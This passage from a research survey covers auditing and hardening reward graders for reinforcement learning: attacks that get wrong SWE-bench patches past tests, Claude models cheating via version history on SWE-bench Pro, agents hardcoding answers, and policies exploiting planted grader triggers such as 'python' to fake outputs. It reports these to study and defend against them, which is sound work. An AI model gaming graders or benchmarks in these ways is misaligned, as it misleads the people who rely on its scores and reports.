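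The hardening runs cost an estimated $1.45 per Terminal Bench task in model use, which would be affordable for a pipeline with thousands of graders. The results varied across collections. Opus 5's unaided success rate fell from 93.1% to zero on KernelBench and from 90.1% to 35.1% on SETA. With access to the code, it still passed 81.1% of the time on KernelBench and 74.2% on SETA.

### Wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym

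*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) applied the search to software repair. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write incorrect patches that would pass the existing tests, and Rajan ran those tests on each patch. In the first round, such patches passed for nine of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs that engineers had screened for quality. Two more rounds, which used the logs of earlier failures, added another five tasks, for a total of 14 (about 28.5%).

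On R2E-Gym, a larger collection of repair tasks, Rajan sampled 20 tasks and allowed one attempt at each. Sixteen gave a clear result, and in four of those (25%) the grader accepted the wrong patch. More attempts might well have raised this figure, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. Both samples are small, and the SWE-bench tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

Running the tests shows that they accept a patch, but not that the patch is wrong. Rajan counts a patch as wrong mainly because the model wrote it to be wrong. Some of the 18 cases could therefore be harmless variants, as reviewers found with some of the supposedly wrong patches for SWE-Gym.

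Public results suggest that the weak tests affect scores. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, success was 14.14 percentage points higher on the 14 tasks with weak tests than on the other 35, after adjusting for human difficulty ratings. The 95% confidence interval is narrow (11.80 to 16.48), but every submission attempted the same 49 tasks, so adding submissions doesn't show whether weak tests on other tasks would have the same effect. The tasks with weak tests may also be easier in ways that the ratings miss.

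### Repair tests that reject the correct patch

Rajan then tried to repair 11 of the weak tasks. One model wrote additional tests, and a model judge read each test and decided whether it would catch the wrong patch. According to the judge, this repaired 10 of the 11 tasks. Rajan ran eight of the tests the judge had endorsed. One worked, six failed on the correct patch, and the test runner couldn't load the eighth. Some of the six had faulty imports or calls, and others expected the opposite of the function's intended behavior.

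Adding such a test to a grader would make the task impossible to pass honestly. This could make the grader worse, since the coding agents in EvilGenie hardcoded answers far more often on problems with faulty tests.

Rajan therefore added a gate that runs each new test on the correct patch before the judge reads it. Of 105 tests with a clear result, 65 failed on the correct patch. This is the 61.9% defect rate that Gupta and Joshi cite. The gate leaves many tasks without a usable test at first, so retries make a large difference:

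| Repair procedure | Tasks counted as repaired |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 10 of 11 |
| Gate and judge, no retries | 3 of 11 |
| Gate and judge, with retries | 9 of 11 |
| Same, with one vote by the judge instead of three | 8 of 11 |

The result without retries is a projection from the first run's tests. Rajan expected retries to work better if the prompt asked for a different kind of test, but a plain request for more tests also repaired nine tasks.

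Even these nine repairs are only partly confirmed. The gate runs a test on the correct patch, but the judge still decides whether the test catches the wrong one. Running the test on both patches would settle this for that pair, and Meta's ACH already does the equivalent with its mutants.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

Attackers look for false positives, so their search reveals little about correct solutions that the tests reject. Such rejections were a main reason OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults.

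In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require specific implementation details. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. The audit also found other kinds of faults.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites this audit as evidence that the tests could pass incorrect solutions, but the audit mainly found that they rejected correct ones. The audit's 59.4% and Rajan's 28.5% measure opposite errors on different selections of tasks. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, where false negatives are likely to be common, so its percentage doesn't apply to all 500 problems. Together, the audits show that careful human screening had left both kinds of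 error in the benchmark.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce a reference fix or specific details of the problem text for at least some tasks. Repairing the tests would not help, because a memorized fix is correct and would still pass.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it had a different weakness. Agents often found the reference solution in the project's version history. Luo and colleagues compared Claude models on 49 tasks that all of them had passed and confirmed that Claude Fable 5 cheated on 73% of the tasks. The cheating rate was 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra, on somewhat different sets of tasks.

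### What a failed attack proves

A confirmed attack exposes a real bug in the grader. Failed attacks don't prove the grader correct, because they only bound how often one attacker succeeds with a given level of access and number of attempts. For example, Opus 5's success rate against the same hardened Terminal Bench graders ranged from 5.2% to 63.1%, depending on what information it had.

The number of attempts matters just as much. The formula that bounds the share of surviving mutants also applies to failed attacks. The hacker-fixer loop ends after three failures, which bounds the attacker's success rate at 63%. Bringing the bound below 5% takes 59 failures. The formula is only a rough guide here because it assumes independent attempts, and later attempts in the loop learn from earlier ones.

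Training gives a policy far more chances to find an exploit. Suppose an exploit appears by chance in one in 1,000 rollouts. Three attacks with the same odds would miss it 99.7% of the time, but a training run with 40,960 rollouts would produce it about 41 times even if the policy learned nothing. Reinforcement would then make it more common. The policy also learns from its scores, whereas Zhong and colleagues tested successive KernelBench graders on one fixed set of stored attacks.

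Replaying an old attack is even weaker evidence that a grader has been fixed. Wang and colleagues attacked ten agent benchmarks with a system called BenchJack and had a coding agent patch the flaws it found. The original attacks then nearly always failed, but when BenchJack searched the patched benchmarks again, its success rate fell by more than half on only four of them. Those four already had better isolation and more structured scoring. Three rounds of attacking and patching brought the success rate below 10% on all four, and to zero on two.

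Luo and colleagues found the same problem in three repair cases, where a patch closed the route that an agent had used but left the protected information available by another route. So they run new attempts after each repair and judge every pass again. None of the attempts on their final patches reached the protected information.

Even a fresh search before training can miss bugs that the policy finds later. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding model on 256 tasks with exploitable graders. Repairing each task separately before training fixed only nine, and cheating averaged 37.2% of rollouts during training, compared with 36.9% without a defence. Sharing those early patches across similar tasks fixed 192 and reduced cheating to 0.05%. The early search never found the weaknesses in the remaining 64 tasks, which were fixed only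 when the search and repairs continued during training.

The starting policy's behavior does not reliably predict later cheating either. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 training runs on coding tasks and recorded when cheating first appeared in at least half of the rollouts. Some policies that cheated more at the start took longer to reach that point than policies that had hardly cheated. The timing also changed with the learning rate, the order of the tasks and the number of rollouts per task, so a grader that resists attack under one training recipe may fail early under another.

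## Checking shaped rewards that have no right verdict

A tester can tell from a single output whether an attack on a pass-or-fail grader worked, because each output has a correct verdict. A shaped reward for a robot gives a number at every step, and no particular number is correct. Multiplying all the numbers by ten doesn't change which behaviour is best, but a small change to one of them can. A tester has to find which behaviour collects the largest total over a whole attempt, which depends on the physics of the environment as well as the code.

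*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) states the problem using a distinction from 2009, between the reward that an agent learns from and the fitness by which a designer judges the result. The designer wants the reward function R that maximises

E[F(A_M(R))]

Here A_M(R) is the policy that a learning algorithm produces from R in environment M, and F is a task metric that scores the policy. A reward for grasping might give points for moving the gripper closer, touching the object and lifting it, but the designer judges the reward by how often the trained arm picks up the object. Because F scores only the policy, the obvious way to test R is to train a policy on it.

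### Eureka's loop

People have long designed rewards this way by hand. According to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), all eight research teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove well enough. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave this job to GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 reads a short description of the task and the environment's source code, without any existing reward code.
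2. It writes 16 candidate reward functions in Python. Each returns a total and its separate components, such as a payment for closeness to a target.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate that runs.
4. The task metric F scores the policies, and the candidate with the best policy wins.
5. GPT-4 receives the winning code, along with the values of F and of each component at intervals during training, and writes 16 revised candidates.

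For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, which allows up to 400 training runs. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Without the record of components, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

Before training, Eureka checks only that the reward code runs, so it relies on trial training to test whether the reward works. That test uses the scoring function F, which came with the benchmarks. GPT-4 sees the scores but can't change how F computes them. On 20 of the tasks, F records only success or failure, so a developer could test F on those tasks with the methods for pass-or-fail graders.

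Ma and colleagues warn that F may not fully match what people want. In one experiment, they replaced the automatic feedback with a person's comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. A large majority of 20 people preferred the resulting gait, which was a little slower, to the one from the best automatic reward.

Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, and a few correlated negatively but trained much better policies. Differential testing against an expert's reward would therefore have been misleading. A large disagreement between two shaped rewards is weak evidence of a bug in either.

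### What later systems check before training

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to score robot behaviour, describes model-written scoring code as "ranked by a task metric or only tested for execution". Three later systems fit this description, with some variation.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes LEARN-Opt, a system with separate modules for writing reward functions, training and evaluation. Before training, LEARN-Opt runs each reward function and checks the type and shape of its output. If a check fails, the model receives the error and repairs the code. The larger change is that LEARN-Opt evaluates candidates after training without a human-written success metric F. Instead, models propose measurements of success, write code for them, and form three "analysers"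 that vote on the best candidate.

The best reward from ten LEARN-Opt searches was roughly as good as the best from ten Eureka searches. But for both systems, the average search produced a worse reward than the environment's original one on all five tasks. Model-written metrics can evidently lead LEARN-Opt to a good reward, but it was more reliable on some tasks when given human-written metrics. With new random seeds, the average distance of a simulated quadcopter from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46, and the average speed of a four-legged robot rose from 5.30 to 7.01.

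*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) organises the search as a tree of revisions. If a reward function crashes, the model receives the error message and corrects the code. The model also considers how an expert would do the task and estimates how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy. This estimate helps when every early policy scores close to zero and F can't separate them. However, it only influences which reward the system revises next, and each new reward still gets a training run.

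Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, applied the loop to a three-billion-parameter language model that solves school mathematics problems. Another model wrote 50 extra reward functions, to be added to three fixed ones that check the format and the answer. Each had to pass four checks:

1. It imports only approved libraries.
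2. It runs in a locked-down environment.
3. It still works with access to only a few permitted functions and constants.
4. Given dummy inputs, it returns a list of numbers of the right length.

These checks protect the training machine and prevent crashes, but they reveal little about what a model will learn from the reward. Three of the 50 rewards passed all four checks and then ruined training. The models trained with them had F1 scores of 0.059, 0.105 and 0.172, compared with 0.609 for the model trained with the fixed rewards alone. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with wrong or unreadable answers. Ahmadi and colleagues blame large penalties that applied whether or not the answer was right.

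The same gap appears in robot control. In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, Eureka wrote eight rewards for pressing a button, and all eight passed the checks before training. After a million training steps on each, the best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst never pressed it.

### Checking the order of whole attempts

Some pairs of attempts have a correct order, even though no total reward is correct in itself. CARD, a system included in the comparison in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, stores attempts from earlier rounds and checks whether a new reward ranks the successes above the failures. This takes far less computation than training. But the stored attempts come from policies trained on earlier rewards, so they may not include a bad behaviour that scores well only under the new reward.

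People can rank the behaviours instead. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how well a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's preferences, and cautions that the result may mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

A formal specification determines the correct sign of each score as well as how scores should be ordered. Wan and colleagues give the example of a gripper that must close within 0.25 metres of a table. The score is positive if it closes at 0.1 metres, higher at 0.05, and negative at 0.3. A tester can check the sign as a pass-or-fail verdict, then check that the score rises as the gripper gets closer to the table.

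The mathematics rewards show how an ordering test can find a fault without any training. The fixed rewards give 5 points for correct formatting. They add 3 for an exact answer, 1.5 for one that matches only after stray spaces are removed, and 0.9 for a wrong number within 10% of the right one. The best reward from the search adds 3 points for at least three lines of reasoning and 1 point for a single line. Adding up these values for two correctly formatted responses gives:

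| Response | Format | Answer | Reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer with a stray space, one line of reasoning | 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Answer wrong by 5%, three lines of reasoning | 5 | 0.9 | 3 | 8.9 |

The wrong response scores higher. Without the added reward, the totals are 6.5 and 5.9, which is the right order. The fault probably did little harm in this experiment, because the trained model usually wrote about six lines and so nearly always earned the full 3 points. A policy whose reasoning varied more in length could learn to pad it.

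### Potential-based shaping

For one kind of shaping, theory guarantees that the added reward can't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. For a step from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, usually just below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Over T steps, the discounted sum is

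Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), for t from 0 to T − 1

Every potential in the sum except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. This leaves only the Φ(s_0) term, which depends only on the starting state. From a given start, the shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's total, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

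The form is also necessary, in that any other kind of added reward changes the best policy for at least one combination of original reward and environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by identifying every change to a reward that preserves the best policies in a given task.

Suppose a robot on a track starts five steps from its goal and gets a reward of 10 for reaching it, which ends the attempt. To guide the robot, a programmer adds a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for each step back. The difference form, with Φ equal to minus the distance to the goal and γ equal to 1, would instead add 1 for a step forward and −1 for a step back.

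| Behaviour | Total with the step bonus | Total with the difference form |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 5 + 10 = 15 | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| Pace one step forward and one back, for 100 steps | 50 | 0 |

With the step bonus, pacing earns 50, compared with 15 for walking straight to the finish and 10 for the finishing bonus alone. The code runs and returns a sensible number at every step, so none of the pre-training checks in Eureka's successors would reject it. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known shaping bugs to rewards that lack the difference form. In a 1998 case, a simulated cyclist rode in loops to repeatedly collect the reward for approaching its goal.

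A tester can catch this with property-based testing that generates paths returning to their starting point and checks that the shaping rewards along each path sum to zero. The smallest counterexample is a single step forward and back, for which the step bonus gives a total of 1. This test works even if the tester doesn't know Φ.

With discounting, the test needs a correction. If γ is 0.99, pacing for 100 steps under the difference form gives a discounted total of 5 × (1 − 0.99^100), or about 3.2, instead of 0. The tester should compare the discounted total with γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), which requires knowing Φ. If attempts end at different places, the γ^T Φ(s_T) term no longer vanishes and can make some endings score higher than others. Setting the potential to zero at every ending removes this term.

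Many useful rewards would fail the test. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts rewarding the value of Φ at each step with rewarding an improvement in Φ. Eureka's published reward for turning an object in a robot hand depends on how close the object is to the target at each moment, so returning to the same position still earns reward. In other tasks, such as spinning a pen, repetition is the goal. A failure is therefore a reason to look for a loop the agent could exploit, but it doesn't prove that one exists. Passing is also limited evidence, because the guarantee covers only the shaping. If the finishing bonus rewards the wrong thing, potential-based shaping preserves that mistake.

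### Distances between reward functions

Two reward functions may look different and still favour the same policies, so comparing their raw values isn't enough. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, define a distance called EPIC that ignores scale and potential-based shaping. The calculation first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

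The expectation averages over random states S and S′ and random actions A. If someone adds a potential to R, the extra terms cancel and C stays the same. The next step is to compute the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions, which are single steps from one state to the next. The distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for rewards that are exact opposites.

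A small EPIC distance limits how much a policy can lose by optimising the wrong reward. The loss is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the distance, ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K depends on how well the sample covers the transitions that the best policies make. K can be very large even with uniform sampling, so in practice EPIC is more useful for ranking rewards than for guaranteeing that one is safe.

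EPIC can also detect differences that trial training misses. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards for a small grid with a cliff. If every move works as intended, both rewards have the same best route, and a policy trained on either would look fine. The EPIC distance between them is still 0.27, because if moves sometimes slip, the best route under one of them is longer and stays away from the edge.

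The sample of transitions matters a great deal. To show this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward for a maze, Mirage, that equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it pays more than the goal does. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, measured on transitions from three sources, and the true return of a policy trained on it (closer to zero is better):

| Reward | Random policy | Expert policy | Mixture of both | Return after training |
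|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

On transitions from the random or the expert policy, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than the reward learned from labels does, but training on Mirage produces the worst policy in the table. The random policy rarely gets past the wall to the spot, and the expert policy gains nothing by going there. Only the mixture visits the spot often enough to reveal the fault.

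Later work addresses other weaknesses. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's standard form evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike their training data, where the rewards are unreliable. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with samples that contain few of the possible transitions. *STARC* (Skalse et al., 2023) defines distances that bound the worst-case loss from below as well as above, so a large distance implies a large worst-case loss.

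All these distances need a reference reward, and a developer who already had a trusted one might not need a model to write another. When no trusted reference exists, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards produced by different methods and favouring the largest group. But as with paired graders, agreement is weaker evidence if one language model wrote all the rewards. The most practical reference is probably a success check that returns 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. EPIC can confirm that a shaped reward is equivalent to this check, but it will also give a nonzero distance for any useful reward whose shaping isn't potential-based.

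### Trial training as evidence

Trial training uses the real learning algorithm, which searches for behavior that gets a high reward. Neither the random nor the expert sample revealed the flaw in Mirage, but training on Mirage produced a policy with a very poor true return. Trial training also exposed the three rewards that passed every sandbox check and then ruined the mathematics model.

The time required varies widely. The search over 50 mathematics rewards took about 40 hours on one graphics processor, or 48 minutes per reward, and Ahmadi and colleagues expect the time to grow roughly in proportion to model size. For a large model, a developer could have time to try only a few candidates.

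A failed run doesn't prove that the reward is bad, because the learning algorithm may have failed to optimise it. A good result can also mislead. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a reward that ranks them A, C, B. The trained policy goes to A, so the reward looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the state the user likes least.

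Results also depend on the random seed. LEARN-Opt used one seed throughout its search. With that seed, policies trained on its ten final rewards for opening a cabinet kept the drawer open 36% of the time on average, compared with 15% for four new seeds. These averages are rough because results varied widely between rewards, but they suggest that a developer should retrain on the winning reward with several seeds.

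Ahmadi and colleagues ranked their rewards on the same 1,319 test questions they used for the final results, which favours rewards that happened to do well on those questions. With so many questions, luck could explain a few percentage points, but probably not the rise in accuracy from 43.8% with the fixed rewards to 64.9% with the best added one.

A trial also covers only the behaviour that the policy reaches in the time allowed. In the train puzzles, the shortcut appeared only after about 250 steps, so a shorter trial would have missed it.

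Finally, the task metric may itself reward the wrong behaviour. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated videos of trained robots. Their ratings of task completion correlated well with the benchmark score on a set of simple manipulation tasks (0.78), but poorly on tasks where the robot assists a patient (0.36) and on humanoid control (0.26). One policy scored well on scratching a simulated patient's itch, but it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. In the walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned over 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

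The researchers then wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the nine trained policies. A developer can test a new reward or task metric the same way before any training, by scripting a few bad behaviours, such as pacing, standing still or thrashing, and checking that each scores well below a competent attempt. Like the attacks on pass-or-fail graders, this test catches only behaviours somebody thought to try, but testing each one takes a single simulated run instead of a full training run.

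## What training experiments show about imperfect graders

An audit can find more defects in a grader than a developer has time to fix, so it helps to know which ones harm the policy. Several teams have measured this by training the same model with graders that differ in a known way, then scoring the trained policies with a more accurate grader. The results range from no measurable harm to total collapse.

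### The signal under random errors

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, and its errors depend on nothing else about the output. A correct output then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.3. If a share c of the group is correct, the mean score is 0.3 + 0.6c. Subtracting it gives these average advantages:

correct output: 0.9 − (0.3 + 0.6c) = 0.6(1 − c)

wrong output: 0.3 − (0.3 + 0.6c) = −0.6c

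With a perfect grader they would be 1 − c and −c. The errors therefore multiply the learning signal by 0.6, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Statisticians call this difference Youden's index, or J.

The VerifierBench score is J multiplied by 100, so GPT-6 Astra's graders had an average J of 0.62. This average is misleading because about a third of the graders accepted no correct solution, which leaves nothing to learn from on their tasks, while most of the others had a much higher J.

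GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, σ. In a large group, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong outputs is then J/σ. For the grader above, this gap is 61% of a perfect grader's when half the outputs are correct and 38% when one in ten is correct, so random errors slow learning most on hard tasks.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow this signal over a whole training run. If p is the probability of a wrong output, their simplest model gives

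dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, wrong outputs eventually die out, however noisy the grader. If J is zero, p stays where it is, and if J is negative, wrong outputs take over. In this model, random errors change how fast the policy learns but not what it ends up learning. That conclusion assumes no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Many training recipes include one, called a KL penalty, and accuracy then settles at a level that depends on J.

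To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps and flipped the verdicts of the tests at fixed rates. The untrained model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems. The table gives averages over five runs:

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
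| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Training helped whenever J was positive and destroyed the model's ability when J was slightly negative. The runs were too short to show whether the policies trained with noisy graders would have caught up.

In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict the opposite order. The J/σ term explains the result better. At 12.8% accuracy, the gap is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives, because a rare reward stands out more. In groups of eight, the first gap is only about 25% larger than the second, since most groups in the false-negative case contain no reward. By symmetry, the order reverses once more than half of the outputs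 are correct, so the finding may hold only for hard tasks.

Other experiments with random errors partly match the theory. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study, which used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes over the data, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

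Random rewards, which have a J of 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same benchmark by 21.4 points, which seems to contradict the theory. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possible explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them. This matters for the field because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model.

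### Planted triggers in arithmetic

A policy can change a grader's error rates, which the theory of random errors treats as fixed. For example, the faulty route grader's J starts at 0.5 but falls to 0 if all the policy's wrong answers become direct jumps from A to D.

Egashira and colleagues planted errors of this kind in a grader for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. An exact grader scored every rollout alongside the faulty one, so they could follow the true accuracy throughout. They trained two models for 500 steps, always on new questions. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of the test questions and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%. The table gives the accuracy after training:

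| Error planted in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
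| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. One is a delay, in which the policy learns more slowly but ends close to the accuracy of clean training. Random errors mostly caused a delay, and so did rejecting the formula marker, because the policy stopped using it. The main exception is OLMo's 80.0%. OLMo may have spent much of its training above 50% accuracy, where the J/σ formula predicts that false negatives do more harm than false positives.

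In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stops improving too early. When the grader accepted near misses, the false-positive rate reached almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every rollout then passed, so the policy had little to learn from. Accuracy at these plateaus overstates how much the model learned, because training also makes its answers less random. Untrained Qwen already solved 53.3% of the questions when sampled less randomly.

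In a collapse, the policy loses ability it already had. The two keywords led to such different results because each came with a different way of answering. Under the "Certainly" grader, the policy opened with that word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Under the "python" grader, it wrote code it could not run and made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

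J can't account for the collapse. The "python" grader never rejects a correct answer, so its J can't fall below 0, and the theory of random errors predicts that accuracy will at worst stay the same. Accuracy probably collapsed instead because the same trick works on every question and is much easier to learn than decimal arithmetic.

False negatives did much less damage, even in an extreme case. One grader rejected every answer in English, and at first nearly all the correct answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to get past the language detector with repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic. A policy has no such workaround if the grader rejects every answer to some type of question.

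### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

To predict which triggers do damage, Egashira and colleagues measured two properties of each one before training. The initial frequency is the share of the untrained model's outputs that contain the trigger. The conditional advantage is

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the outputs y that contain trigger t

where A* is the advantage that a perfect grader would give. In a group of eight with four correct answers, for example, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. A phrase that appears in three correct answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of 0.5. If it appears in one correct answer and three wrong ones, the value is −0.5.

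They estimated both numbers from 9,216 outputs, then trained OLMo once with each of 51 three-word phrases as the trigger. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

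The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but only "reason step by", the more frequent one, caused a collapse. The policy learned to repeat the prompt's instructions, which contain that phrase, and never gave an answer. "Let me verify" was rarer, and the policy learned to solve the sums without it. Phrases that tended to appear in correct answers led to plateaus. They spread even when they were rare, because training on correct answers reinforced them too.

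Gupta and Joshi summarise the predictor as conditional advantage times initial frequency. A strongly negative product does identify the collapse here, but the product doesn't rank the outcomes. The phrase with the best result had a slightly negative product (−0.008), and both phrases with positive products did worse. Keeping the two numbers separate, as Egashira and colleagues do, works better. The frequency affects whether the model learns the trigger during training, and the sign of the conditional advantage shows whether the trigger comes with correct or wrong answers.

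A grader's overall error rate doesn't show which wrong answers it accepts or how a particular policy will respond to them. Egashira and colleagues took a grader that accepts near misses and restricted it to near misses on one side of the right answer. It then accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but the policies ended up worse, probably because the reward now pushed them to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate. The effect of an error also depended on the model being trained. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the trigger word that ruined the other models had no effect on it. But it collapsed under most of the near-miss graders, which had only held the other models back.

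A trigger that works only some of the time is less dangerous. When "python" earned a reward in 80% of cases, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policies didn't exploit it. A trigger that produces a reward half the time earns 0.5 on average, so a policy that can solve most questions gets more reward by solving them.

Using an exact grader on some training steps also helped. With one every tenth step, learning was delayed instead of plateauing, but preventing the "python" collapse required one every second step. In most cases the policy still produced the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work.

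Measuring conditional advantage requires correct verdicts on a sample of the model's outputs, so it still needs a second source of truth. Each of the 51 phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs, so the experiments did not cover the rare exploits that are hardest to find before training. The main results held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Weak tests on real programming tasks

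In a real test suite, false positives are wrong programs that happen to pass, not planted triggers. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how such errors affect training, an experiment Rajan had called for in an audit of repair tasks.

The tasks come from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of the problems for 400 steps, with five random seeds. In one group of runs, the reward was based on the original tests, and in the other, on the added tests alone. Everything else was the same. Zhang then used the added tests to score both groups on 292 problems kept out of training.

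The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the resulting policies scored only 0.20 points worse on the held-out problems. Zhang had decided in advance to treat a loss below 1.5 points as acceptable, and the loss was below 0.75 points with 95% confidence. But training improved both groups by only 2 to 3 points on held-out MBPP problems and by less than 2 on a second benchmark, so a loss of 0.75 points would still be about a third of the gain.

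The weak tests rewarded wrong programs. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every passing program was a false positive, so wrong programs received all the positive advantage. Yet the share of false positives among rewarded rollouts barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. For the task with the largest persistent problem, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, so Zhang concludes that the tests selected existing errors and did not create new ones.

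A cheap audit before training predicted where the false rewards would fall. It takes 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counts how many of those that pass the original tests fail the added ones. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models:

| Model | Rank correlation between audit and false rewards | Extra share of false positives on tasks the audit flagged | False positives that were really wrong |
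|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.80 | 43.8 points | 48% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.81 | 45.6 points | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.70 | 34.4 points | 63% |

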